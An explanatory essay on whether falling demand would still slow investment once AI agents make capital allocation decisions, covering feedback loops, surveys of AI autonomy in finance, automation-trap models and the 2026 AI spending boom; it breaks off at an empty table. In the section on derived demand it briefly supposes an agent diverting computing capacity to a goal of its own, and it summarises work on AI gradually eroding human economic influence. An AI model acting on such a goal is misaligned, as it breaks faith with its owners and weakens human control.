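# What happens to economic feedback loops when AI agents make capital allocation decisions

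## How falling demand slows investment

When customers buy less, firms normally invest less. A manufacturer with idle machines puts off ordering new ones, and a retailer with half-empty shops stops opening more. This response, the demand brake, keeps firms from building capacity that nobody will use. It works through capital allocation, which means decisions by firms, lenders and investors about where to put their money and whether to spend it at all. People have made most of those decisions, with software to help them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can take actions along the way, such as placing an order or moving money. If agents come to allocate capital, the brake will depend partly on how they respond when sales fall.

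Two pieces published within a fortnight of each other in early 2026 took opposite views on whether falling demand would slow investment. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is a fictional investment memo dated June 2028, explicitly presented as a scenario, not a prediction. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. As AI improves, companies lay off office workers, who then spend less. The companies that sold to those workers respond to thinner margins by buying more AI, which allows more layoffs. The memo calls this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake".

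"Negative" there means harmful, but engineers use the word for a loop that counteracts a change, so plainer names help. In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more change in the same direction, and in a balancing loop, it causes a response that counteracts it. Citrini's spiral is a reinforcing loop, and the demand brake is a balancing loop that does not take effect in the scenario.

Citrini argues that the cause of an ordinary recession corrects itself. When builders overbuild, for example, construction slows, interest rates fall and construction picks up again. In Citrini's scenario, AI spending doesn't correct itself this way because it replaces other spending. A company that used to pay $100 million a year for staff and $5 million for AI now pays $70 million and $20 million. Its AI bill has quadrupled, but the combined cost has fallen from $105 million to $90 million, so weak sales give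 it no obvious reason to stop spending on AI. Human managers make all of these choices in the scenario, and each choice is sensible for their own company.

Johnson (2026), in *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?*, replied to Citrini that firms invest for expected returns and would not keep pouring money into AI while their customers disappeared. Consumer spending is roughly 68 to 70% of American GDP, and a collapse in it would cut revenue, margins and cash flow, which would limit what firms can invest. Johnson argued that investment would therefore slow, because "AI does not autonomously allocate capital" and people invest less when demand falls. Economists raised other objections to Citrini, but this one depends on people making the investment decisions.

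The premise was a fair description of March 2026. Johnson does not seem to have expected it to stay true without intervention, since he proposes kill-switches and human checkpoints for highly autonomous agents wherever a failure could spread through the system. His reply partly shows what would happen if the premise stopped being true, because it describes two different limits on a firm's investment. Low expected returns restrain a firm only if someone looks at them and acts accordingly, while running out of cash restrains it whoever is in charge.

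### Four routes from weak sales to lower investment

Falling demand slows investment most directly by lowering the sales firms expect, an effect economists call the accelerator. A firm wants capital (machines, buildings, software) in some proportion to what it sells, so its investment depends on both the level of its sales and how they are changing.

Suppose capital is twice yearly sales and a tenth of it wears out each year. At sales of 100 the firm owns 200 of capital and spends 20 a year on replacement. Now sales fall to 95, and the managers expect them to stay there. They want 190 of capital. Wear has already brought the 200 down to 180, so they buy 10. A 5% fall in sales has halved investment. As a formula:

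investment = 2 × expected sales − 0.9 × last year's capital

At sales of 90, the firm invests nothing. Below that, it owns more equipment than it wants and can only wait for the surplus to wear out. Real firms keep spare capacity, order equipment years ahead, and wait to see whether a drop in sales lasts. The rule is therefore right that investment falls when sales do, but it exaggerates how quickly this happens.

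Falling demand also slows investment by making individual projects less attractive. Net present value (NPV) is the value today of the cash a project should bring in, minus its cost. Firms reduce each future year's cash by a discount rate, because money later is worth less than money now. Many also set a hurdle rate, the lowest expected return they will approve. Suppose a machine costs 100, lasts five years, and brings in 50 a year in sales against 22 in running costs, leaving 28 a year in cash. At a 10% discount rate, that cash is worth about 106 today, so the NPV is about 6 and the return is a little over 12%. If sales fall by 5% and running costs stay the same, the yearly cash drops to 25.5, which is worth about 97 today over the five years. The NPV is then about minus 3 and the return is below 9%, so a firm with a 10% hurdle rate rejects the machine.

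Citrini's argument changes both of these calculations. The return on a machine that replaces workers comes from saved wages, which depend much less on sales. If the same machine saved 28 a year in wages, and a 5% fall in work reduced that saving by 5%, to 26.6, the NPV would still be just above zero. The accelerator calculation also changes if AI raises the capital a firm wants from 2 to 2.2 times its sales. At sales of 95, the firm now wants 209 of capital, so without miscalculating it invests 29 instead of the 20 it used to invest, even though its customers are buying less. In this example, the desired ratio has to rise only about 5%, to roughly 2.1, to fully offset the effect of lower sales on investment. Johnson is right that firms invest for expected returns, but that alone does not answer Citrini, because the return on replacing labour can survive a fall in demand that would make an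 ordinary expansion unprofitable.

Falling sales can force a firm to cut investment even if nobody there has changed their mind about what is worth buying. Firms pay for much of their investment out of their own earnings. Suppose a firm has sales of 100, running costs of 75 and interest payments of 5. It has 20 left, exactly enough to replace its worn-out equipment each year. If sales fall to 95 and costs stay the same, it has only 15 left and must borrow 5 or replace less. The fall in sales can also make borrowing harder. Suppose the firm owes 70 and its lender caps debt at three times earnings before interest. The cap falls from 75 to 60, so a firm that could have borrowed another 5 is now 10 over the limit.

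In Citrini's scenario, companies keep investing for a while as demand falls, because cutting payroll frees more cash than the AI costs. But each job cut yields its savings only once, and the lost customers don't come back. Credit also dries up after a wave of loan defaults, but this only speeds up the downward spiral. Citrini says little about how firms without credit would keep paying for more AI each year, which looks like a gap in the scenario.

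The last way falling demand slows investment is through share prices. Tobin's q, named after the economist James Tobin, is a firm's market value divided by what it would cost to replace its capital. A firm with 200 of capital and a market value of 240 has a q of 1.2. Investors value its capital at more than the replacement cost, so expansion should raise the firm's value. If weak sales reduce the market value to 180, q falls to 0.9. A new plant would then be worth less than it cost, and anyone who wants capacity could get it more cheaply by buying an existing firm.

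In Citrini's scenario, by contrast, falling share prices lead companies to spend more on AI. In the memo, the software company ServiceNow loses 18% of its share price, cuts 15% of its staff and puts the savings into AI, while boards across the industry demand answers with shares down 40 to 60%. Frightened directors could plausibly react this way. The scenario and the q argument can both hold for the same firm, because the scenario concerns how a company divides its budget and q concerns how much new capital is worth having at all.

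These routes slow investment either by changing what a decision-maker chooses or by limiting the money available. With expected sales and NPV, the decision-maker sees weaker demand and chooses to spend less. With cash and credit, investment slows because the money is no longer there, whatever the decision-maker wants. Share prices can work in both ways. Managers may heed or ignore a low share price, but if the firm needs outside money, it must sell new shares at that price.

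Replacing managers with an AI agent may change whether, and how quickly, a firm chooses to cut investment when demand falls. The agent might respond to sales figures faster than any committee, or it might pursue a goal that depends little on sales. Financial constraints apply whoever makes the decision, but they can take years to limit investment if the firm has a large cash pile or investors willing to keep funding it. If the lender's decisions are also automated, these constraints depend partly on how the lender's system interprets falling demand.

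### The same brake deepens a slump

For a single firm, this brake on investment is usually worth preserving, but one firm's investment is another firm's sales. In the accelerator example, the firm lost 5 of sales and ordered 10 less equipment in response, so its suppliers lost twice as much as it did. If the whole 10 falls on one supplier of the same size, its sales drop from 100 to 90 and the rule cuts that supplier's investment to zero. The people who would have built and installed the equipment earn less, so they spend less too. The balancing loop inside each firm is therefore part of a reinforcing loop across the economy, which gives recessions much of their force even without AI.

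An agent that keeps ordering 20 a year when sales fall supports its suppliers' sales while others are cutting, but it may also build up capital that nobody needs. Which effect matters more depends on how long sales stay down. The table compares a firm that follows the accelerator rule with one that invests 20 every year regardless of sales. Both start with sales of 100 and capital of 200.

| Sales in years 1, 2 and 3 | Investment by the firm that follows sales | Surplus capital in year 3 at the firm that always invests 20 |
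|---|---|---|
| 95, 100, 100 | 10, 29, 20 | 0 |
| 95, 95, 95 | 10, 19, 19 | 10 |
| 95, 90, 85 | 10, 9, 8 | 30 |

If the dip lasts a year, the firm that ignored it is better off, and so are its suppliers. It has the capital it needs when customers return, and its suppliers avoid seeing their orders halve and then nearly triple. If sales settle at 95, it carries a modest surplus of capital indefinitely, which costs its owners some money but helps its suppliers. In the last row, which is the kind of decline Citrini describes, the firm ends up with 200 of capital when it can use 170, and it has been paying for the difference out of shrinking revenue. If its cash runs out in year 4, with sales still at 85, the brake by constraint finally takes effect and cuts its investment from 20 to zero at once. The firm that had been cutting all along would invest 17 that year, because its sales have stopped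 falling.

An AI agent that ignores falling sales could soften a recession, cause over-building, or do first one and then the other. Judging its decision requires knowing whether the fall in demand is temporary, which is what human managers find hardest to tell.

### How much firms have delegated

People can delegate spending decisions to an agent to different degrees. At the lowest level, the agent gives advice and a person decides whether to act on it. At the next, the agent prepares an order or a payment that a person must approve. Above that, the agent acts alone within limits, such as a cap on each payment or a list of permitted suppliers. With full discretion, it decides how much to spend and on what, limited only by the money available.

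A firm can lose much of the brake that comes from people deciding to invest less when sales fall, even before it gives an agent full discretion. If the agent only advises or needs prior approval, someone who knows that sales are weak can still say no. An agent that acts within limits may not give anyone that chance, and the limits are often fixed sums. If a firm lets an agent spend 20 a year on replacement when sales are 100, the agent can still spend 20 when sales fall to 95, unless someone changes the limit.

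As of late 2026, most of the available evidence comes from finance, and it shows nearly all serious decisions being made at low levels of AI autonomy. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, draws on discussions with its members and found no fully autonomous trading systems. It groups uses of AI by their place in the trading process. Support tools read client messages and draft trade tickets, among other tasks. Input modules, the most common use in trading, forecast prices or volumes and pass the results to conventional software that places the orders. In some systems, AI supplies part of the trading logic, such as choosing the venue for a trade. Price limits, maximum order sizes and position caps operate outside the AI and can block what it proposes.

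A router acts within fairly narrow limits. It chooses where to carry out a purchase that someone else has already decided on, which hardly counts as capital allocation. But the Financial Markets Standards Board lists trading bots with power to act on a person's behalf among the uses that firms are exploring. It places autonomous investment strategies, which would have wide discretion to invest and trade, in the longer term.

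The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates financial authorities internationally, also finds little evidence of generative AI trading with full autonomy. It relies on the same industry review for this, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. It adds that banks remain cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in client-facing business, but several have models that approve or decline new credit or requests for a higher limit, mostly for credit cards and car loans. These models are older kinds of machine learning, not agents, but they do decide where a lender's money goes.

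The most recent figures come from the fourth industry survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Jakubowski (2026) reported in October, in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, that autonomous trading and execution remained limited. According to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news account of a Financial Times story on the survey, 80% of respondents have deployed AI agents and 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expect agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. The survey data are self-reported, and only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire.

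Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. That 2% is a share of uses, while the 2% from 2026 is a share of firms, so the matching numbers don't show that nothing has changed. A firm with fifty AI uses, only one of them an autonomous agent, would count very differently in the two figures.

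Survey results on agent autonomy can depend heavily on wording. CIO Dive cites a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The 93% is probably so far above the 2% because it includes agents with any autonomy, not just high autonomy. An agent that resets a password without asking has some autonomy, but few people would call it high.

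*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) draws on responses from 352 financial firms, collected between October 2025 and January 2026. Some 81% were adopting AI at some level, and 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still running pilots and 23% past that stage. Counting pilots, 273 firms used AI in process automation, but only 106 used it in trading and portfolio work and 76 in treasury and balance-sheet management. Treasury use may well rise, since 44% of the firms further along with AI used it there, against 19% of the rest. Participation was voluntary, and the sample leans towards smaller institutions. The figures also measure only adoption, so they don't show how many of the firms using AI in treasury let it move money.

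Outside the financial industry, the evidence comes mostly from surveys of chief financial officers, who would have to hand over authority to AI. Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CFO Agenda 2026* found that 8% had AI tools or agents working at scale in finance, while 74% said key finance activities were still at the planning or pilot stage. PYMNTS (2025) surveyed 60 finance chiefs at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue and found that they were delegating structured, rule-based tasks to AI. About 45% used AI to monitor working capital and cash flows. This use provides advice at most, although software companies now sell treasury products meant to do more.

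Finance leaders are open to giving AI agents more autonomy than they do in practice. Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte* cites Deloitte's report on finance trends for 2027, in which 77% of finance leaders were comfortable with agents moving towards autonomous decisions but only 14% wanted full autonomy for the more critical ones. PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* reports a survey in which no finance chief would give agents both unrestricted access to company data and permission to execute transactions. Only 8.3% would accept even moderate autonomy, and most wanted a person to approve any step that moved money.

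Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working within human decisions as supervised co-pilots and tightly constrained executors. This is a judgement from a conceptual paper, though it fits the surveys. Johnson's premise was therefore still broadly true of large investment decisions at the end of 2026, but already less true of small consumer loans. It is harder to say how much money agents control. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, note that comparable firm-level data on delegated AI tasks and human override do not yet exist worldwide. Counting adopters can't fill that gap, because a company whose agent pays small invoices counts the same as one whose agent sets the capital budget.

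## Whether the brake holds while people make the decisions

Johnson expects managers to notice that they are losing customers and to invest less. But managers who foresee a collapse might still help cause it if each gains by replacing staff whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this problem mathematically in *The AI Layoff Trap*, with firms' owners making every decision. They start from Citrini's claim that the spiral has no natural brake, and ask why firms that understand the danger would not hold back.

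### Five firms that all lose by automating

In the model, identical firms sell the same product. People do all the work at first. The firms then each decide, simultaneously and only once, how much of their work to hand to AI, which does the same work for less than a worker's wage. Workers spend part of their income on the product, while owners, in the basic version, spend nothing on it. Laid-off workers recover only part of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. Every firm knows this, including how much each layoff reduces demand.

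Five such firms might each have work that costs 60 in wages and would cost 40 if AI did it. Automating saves a firm 20. The laid-off workers would have spent some of the 60 elsewhere, and they earn some of it back in new jobs, so suppose the five firms together lose 30 in sales each time one automates. They share the market equally, so each loses 6, and the firm that automated comes out 14 ahead. If all five automate, each saves 20 but loses 30 in sales, and ends up 10 worse off than if none had automated.

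| Rivals that automate | Change in a firm's profit if it keeps its staff | Change in its profit if it automates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +14 |
| 1 | −6 | +8 |
| 2 | −12 | +2 |
| 3 | −18 | −4 |
| 4 | −24 | −10 |

In every row, automating leaves the firm 14 better off than keeping its staff. Perfect foresight doesn't change the decision, because a manager who correctly predicts that all four rivals will automate still prefers losing 10 to losing 24. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

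A single firm gains from automating when

saving > lost demand ÷ number of firms

but the firms as a group gain only when the saving exceeds the whole of the lost demand. A monopolist with these numbers would bear all 30 of the loss and keep its staff. With two firms, each would bear 15 and automate. Economists usually expect competition to discipline firms, but here it weakens the restraint, since more rivals means a smaller share of the damage for whoever causes it.

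In the fuller version of the model, each further task is harder to automate than the last, so firms stop partway, but they still automate too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay. With very many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit. The gap between the two levels widens if AI also produces more per task, because each firm expects to take customers from its rivals, but they all expand together and none gains market share.

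The five firms could agree to keep their staff, but the agreement would be fragile. An agreement among only three of them wouldn't be worth keeping, because when one member automates, the three together lose 18 in sales and save 20. Four members would lose 24 for the same saving, so they would do better to hold back together, but each could still gain 14 by breaking the agreement. Firms that deal with each other for years can sometimes enforce such agreements by retaliating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work here, because rivals can't easily observe how much a firm has automated and retaliation can't undo a reorganisation. Their model doesn't test this argument, since it covers only a single round. Large layoffs are public, though, so a few big firms could probably monitor one another better than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect.

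Bargaining between a firm and its own workers doesn't solve the problem either, even if each worker has an AI agent to negotiate for them, as some economists have proposed. Workers can demand severance pay, which makes automation less attractive to the firm and gives them money to spend. But most of the lost sales would have gone to rival firms, which take no part in the bargaining.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it imposes on rivals:

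tax = lost demand × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms)

With five firms and a loss of 30, the tax is 24. A firm that automates now saves 20, loses 6 of sales and pays 24. Automating would leave it 10 worse off, so it keeps its staff. In this all-or-nothing example, any tax above 14 would do the same. The advantage of 24 is that it still allows automation that benefits the firms as a group. If automating saved 40, a firm would still gain 10 after the tax, which is what the group gains per firm when everyone automates. A tax on profits would not change the decision, because it shrinks the gain from automating without making it negative. A universal basic income would support sales but leave a firm's gain of 14 from automating unchanged. To levy an automation tax, however, the authority would have to measure automation firm by firm, and a country that acted alone might drive it abroad.

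The model covers staffing but not investment in machines or factories. It is relevant to the demand brake because managers in it can foresee weaker demand and still have good reason not to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be evidence of the trap, since cheaper production normally raises profits, but they acknowledge that layoffs had not reached the necessary scale.

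The model is weaker in how it treats where the money goes. An extension lets owners spend some of their profits, which reduces the problem. With a saving of 20 and a loss of 30, owners would have to spend one and a half times what they saved to eliminate the problem. But the five firms also pay 200 for AI, and nobody in the model spends that income on anything the firms sell. In a whole economy, the AI suppliers would use it to pay staff, build data centres and distribute profits.

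### What it would take for demand to collapse

The best-known replies to Citrini concern this missing spending. *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), from the trading firm Citadel Securities, points out that everything an economy produces must appear as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. If AI raises output, at least one of these must rise. Profits don't disappear, because owners can reinvest, distribute or spend them, and governments can tax them.

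This is a good answer to Citrini's "Ghost GDP", which *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes as output that benefits the owners of computing power but never circulates among human consumers. But it doesn't rule out a slump, because spending equals output in a depression too. Statisticians count unsold goods as investment in inventories, so the two would be equal even in a year when firms filled warehouses with things nobody wanted. The dispute is over whether output would rise at all, which no accounting rule can settle.

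Citadel's more useful argument is that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power, which would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. This balancing loop would not require a fall in sales. Computing prices did rise in 2026. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that prices for older chips at CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, rose 30 to 50% in one quarter, and that Oracle renewed expiring capacity at a 20% premium. But neither figure shows that AI had become more expensive than staff for any task, and high prices also encourage firms to build more data centres.

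Citadel also cites evidence that mass displacement had not begun by February 2026. Daily use of AI at work was stable, and job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. Citadel concludes that a lasting fall in demand would need faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited computing power, all at the same time.

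Shearing (2026), in *On that AI "doom loop"*, a note from the consultancy Capital Economics, mainly criticizes Citrini for treating losses for an industry as losses for the economy. If AI makes travel agents unnecessary, the agents lose income, but their former customers have more to spend on other things. He accepts that demand could still fall if the gains went to a few technology firms as excess profits and those firms saved them. But he argues that governments could then tax the profits and spend the money, and that the pandemic showed they will act on a large scale.

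In 2026 the big technology firms were investing their cash rather than saving it. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. The danger Shearing describes would grow if these firms stopped building and kept the cash, so a later fall in AI investment is more worrying for demand than the boom itself.

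The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out the conditions more exactly. He begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, and demand shrinks to the owners' 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000. Demand collapses because the owners are satiated, meaning they have all they want, and because income has moved to them from workers who spent everything they earned.

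His model of a modern economy has the same features in a milder form. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. There is also some baseline consumption, which grows as prices fall but has a ceiling. If firms produce only what people buy and invest nothing, then

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average share of extra income spent)

With 60% of income going to labour, the average share is 0.62, and baseline consumption of 38 supports output of 100. Imas then lets labour's share fall to 5% and prices fall by 30%. The average share drops to 0.235, and baseline consumption rises only to 40. Output falls to about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before, because the people with money don't want to buy more.

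Imas thinks such a collapse is unlikely, partly because labour's share would have to fall a long way, but his own numbers don't support that reason very well. With baseline consumption at 40, output drops below 100 once labour's share falls below about 57%, and at 50% it is 89. Satiation matters more, because output would hold up even with no labour income if cheaper goods raised baseline consumption from 38 to 80. His conclusion therefore depends more on his other argument, that people keep finding new things to want. Air conditioning and foreign travel were once new wants, and he suggests that AI companions or life extension could be next.

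The more doubtful assumption is that nobody invests the owners' savings. Normally, extra saving lowers interest rates until firms borrow and invest it. In a second version of his model, Imas allows this but sets a minimum interest rate. Before AI, investment is 15% of output. After labour's share collapses, it would have to exceed 50% to keep output at 100, and when firms can't find that many worthwhile projects, output falls to about 37. He adds that governments would probably respond before things went that far, for example with a public fund that pays every citizen a dividend from growing capital income.

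The "Engels' pause", which Lichtenberg describes, is a partial precedent. In late 18th- and early 19th-century Britain, output per person rose while wages stagnated. Some commentators cite this in support of Citrini, and it does show that workers can miss out on the gains from growth for decades. But output kept growing throughout, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse, although stagnant wages hurt demand much less than vanishing wages would.

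### Machines that build machines

All of these replies depend on someone investing what households no longer spend. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki showed in the mid-20th century how far investment alone can support profits. In a closed economy without a government, all income is wages or profits, and all spending is consumption or investment:

wages + profits = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment

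Subtracting wages from both sides gives Kalecki's identity:

profits = investment + consumption out of profits − saving out of wages

Suppose workers earn 70, spend 65 and save 5, while owners consume 15 and invest 20. Output is 100, and profits are 20 + 15 − 5 = 30. Now AI cuts the wage bill to 40, and workers spend all of it. If owners still consume 15 and invest 20, output falls to 75 but profits rise to 35, only because workers have stopped saving. Firms expected to keep the 30 they cut from wages, but their sales fell by 25. To keep output at 100, owners would have to raise their own spending from 35 to 60, which would also raise their profits to 60. Kalecki argued that because owners can decide how much they spend but not how much they earn, their spending as a class determines their profits.

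The identity also casts doubt on one conclusion of *The AI Layoff Trap*, that owners as a whole lose. Suppose the workers at each of the five firms had spent their entire 60 in wages at those firms and find no other income. When all five automate, each firm loses 60 in sales and saves 20 by replacing those wages with a payment of 40 to an AI supplier, which leaves it 40 worse off. If the suppliers have no costs of their own, their profits rise by as much as the firms' profits fall, so total profits don't change even though the workers' spending is gone.

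Kalecki's equation doesn't require households to buy much. Around 1900 the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had already argued that production could keep growing while consumption shrank, as long as industries expanded in the right proportions, because machines could be built to build more machines. He imagined an economy with a single worker left to tend them. The Marxist theorist Rosa Luxemburg replied in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) that this was a merry-go-round, because no capitalist would keep expanding merely to supply other capitalists who were expanding for the same reason. She concluded that capitalism needed buyers from outside the system, such as colonies and peasant economies.

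In a 1967 essay, Kalecki thought Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg were each half right. Tugan-Baranovsky was right that growth without mass consumption is possible if owners keep investing, but he gave no reason why they would. Luxemburg saw that problem but exaggerated it by treating outside markets as the only possible source of demand.

The mathematician John von Neumann formalized the possibility in a growth model published in 1937. In the model, each production process turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others, and the economy reinvests everything beyond what its workers need to live. He proved that such an economy has a maximum rate of balanced growth, and that the matching interest rate equals it.

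A small version with no people shows how it works. An economy starts with 150 machines, which wear out in a year, and 100 units of stored power. It uses 100 machines and all the power to build 180 new machines, and the other 50 machines to generate 120 units of power. The next year it has 20% more of each and can do the same again. If a unit of power costs half as much as a machine, both processes return 20%. A firm with a hurdle rate of 15% would approve every project, and the prices would not show that nobody was consuming anything.

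This example shows that such an economy is possible, but not that it is likely, because von Neumann assumed that everything sells and everyone reinvests. In practice, each owner has to believe that someone will buy next year's machines. People have reasons to doubt this, or to spend their returns on themselves instead of buying another machine. AI agents instructed to reinvest all returns could provide the persistent investment that Tugan-Baranovsky assumed, at least while they had money to invest and their trading partners did the same.

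One reason to doubt that this would happen is that agents work for people. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, call the demand for AI agents "derived demand", because people want agents for what they help them get. Someone who has an agent compare prices for gas grills does so because they want a grill. By extension, whatever an agent buys should also serve some human want, and if the want disappears, so should the purchases. But the paper is about people's demand for agents and says little about what agents themselves would buy. It also sets the condition that an agent must know what its user wants and act on it faithfully, and it notes that adopting agents can make sense for each user and still produce a poor outcome overall. An agent that diverted computing capacity to a goal of its own would break the link between its purchases and human wants.

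Even agents that faithfully carry out their owners' wishes wouldn't guarantee that production serves households. Some people want wealth for its own sake, or for power, and an agent that accumulates factories for them is doing what they want. Derived demand ties investment to the wishes of whoever has the money, which is a weaker restraint than tying it to what the public buys.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies have served people reasonably well partly because they have depended on people as workers and customers. If AI replaces human labour, most people's share of income falls, and their spending has less influence on what firms produce. If AI systems also make more investment and purchasing decisions, competition could reward firms for serving other firms and machines, and the economy could gradually become less responsive to human preferences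 without any AI system seizing power. As people lose economic influence, they may also find it harder to change this through politics.

One counterargument is that people would still own the firms. Shareholders could demand dividends, voters could tax capital, and Imas's public fund would give everyone an income to spend. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that ownership protects people only while they can understand and direct what they own, and that those who let AI run things may outcompete those who don't. They describe a possible path but don't estimate how likely it is. As of late 2026, the largest investment boom was still the choice of human executives, and human investors could refuse to fund it.

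### Investors question the AI boom

In the third quarter of 2025, capital spending at the largest American technology firms exceeded what their operations brought in, which had never happened before, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. They raised over $100 billion of new debt. Until then, profits had paid for nearly all of the construction of AI infrastructure, so lenders had little say in it.

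The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that five large technology firms, which made up 3% of outstanding American investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, accounted for over 15% of new issues in the first months of 2026. Lenders had absorbed this debt easily. The Bank also warned of circular financing, in which technology companies invest in AI firms that then buy their products. In such an arrangement, one firm's investment does become another's profit, as Kalecki's identity implies, but that profit is little evidence that a final customer exists.

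The Bank tested a scenario in which American shares fell by 45% over six quarters as investors lost faith in AI profits. British output fell by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that effect came through more expensive corporate credit and 36% through shares. If the same pattern applied to AI firms, credit markets would be a more important brake than the stock market.

Investors began to show doubts in September. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a day on which the chipmaker Nvidia fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, as investors favoured companies that could profit by cutting AI spending. *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026) reports that these shares fell in October after Barclays downgraded major providers and the research firm Gartner warned about infrastructure spending. On 30 October the Nasdaq fell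 2.9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the losses partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

The large firms did not cut their plans in response. Kitson (2026), in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that week that they would keep spending heavily on data centres and chips. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) puts the plans of these three firms and Meta at $720 to $740 billion for the year, and Meta had just raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion. The combined total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. With two months of the year left, the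 firms had presumably committed most of this money already, so their plans for 2027 are a better test.

Those pointed upwards too, at least at first. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), covers a 5 November note from the investment bank Jefferies. In the note, analysts expected the same four firms to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, over 40% more than in 2026. But Jefferies also saw lenders demanding noticeably higher interest from companies and becoming less willing to finance AI projects. Its strategist Christopher Wood thought the spending race might peak in 2026 or at least pause.

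The firms had one good reason to continue, since customers wanted more computing than the firms could supply. CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% on the year in the third quarter, and its chief executive said it was largely sold out through 2027. Thoelcke sets this against a lower forecast from Stephanie Link, an investor at Hightower, who thought data-centre spending up to 2030 might total $3 to 4 trillion instead of $7 trillion. Investors doubted future returns while current sales were booming, so the episode shows how firms respond to sceptical shareholders but gives little evidence of how they would respond to falling demand. Some of the boom in sales may also depend on circular financing, which would make it a poor guide to what final customers want.

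Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reports another worldwide drop in share prices on 20 November. Meta and Microsoft, which had been refuges in earlier sell-offs, also fell in early trading. In December, investment expectations finally fell for the firms that depend most on outside money. 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of spending by smaller cloud firms and data-centre developers by about 40%, to $754.8 billion for 2027 to 2030. It blamed higher capital costs, permit difficulties and construction delays. The week before, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo had said that growth in the largest firms' AI spending might also have peaked.

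These forecasts come from outside analysts, and the firms may spend more or less than predicted. But the order of events fits the distinction between the two kinds of brake. Executives with strong businesses kept spending despite investors' doubts, while more expensive credit lowered expectations for firms that couldn't fund their own spending. Credit didn't limit all of those firms equally. On the day Bloomberg Intelligence's cut lowered the share prices of smaller cloud firms, CoreWeave announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion in it.

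## What an agent is told to maximise

The technology executives who kept building through the sell-offs of late 2026 acted on their own forecasts, which they could revise whenever they lost confidence in them. An AI agent in the same job would pursue a goal set by someone else, often using that person's forecast too. If neither the goal nor the forecast depends on sales, the agent has no reason to invest less when sales fall, and making it more capable wouldn't give it one. The brake by decision, in which someone sees weaker demand and chooses to spend less, would then fail even though the agent did exactly what its owner asked.

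### One project under five objectives

An agent's objective is what its owner or developer tells or trains it to maximise, together with the limits it must respect. For capital allocation, that means a quantity to maximise, a demand forecast, a discount rate, a time horizon, a spending limit, and conditions for stopping or asking a person. A firm may never write these down in one place, but any agent that spends money must use some version of each, even if it has no spending limit and never has to ask a person.

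Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 12 a year for ever. At a discount rate of 10%, an endless payment is worth the yearly amount divided by the rate, so

NPV = 12 ÷ 0.10 − 100 = 20

If demand falls by a fifth, the payment falls to 9.6. The NPV becomes 96 − 100 = −4, and the firm would do better to keep its money. Whether an agent stops investing depends on its objective.

| The agent's instruction | Its calculation after demand falls | Its decision |
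|---|---|---|
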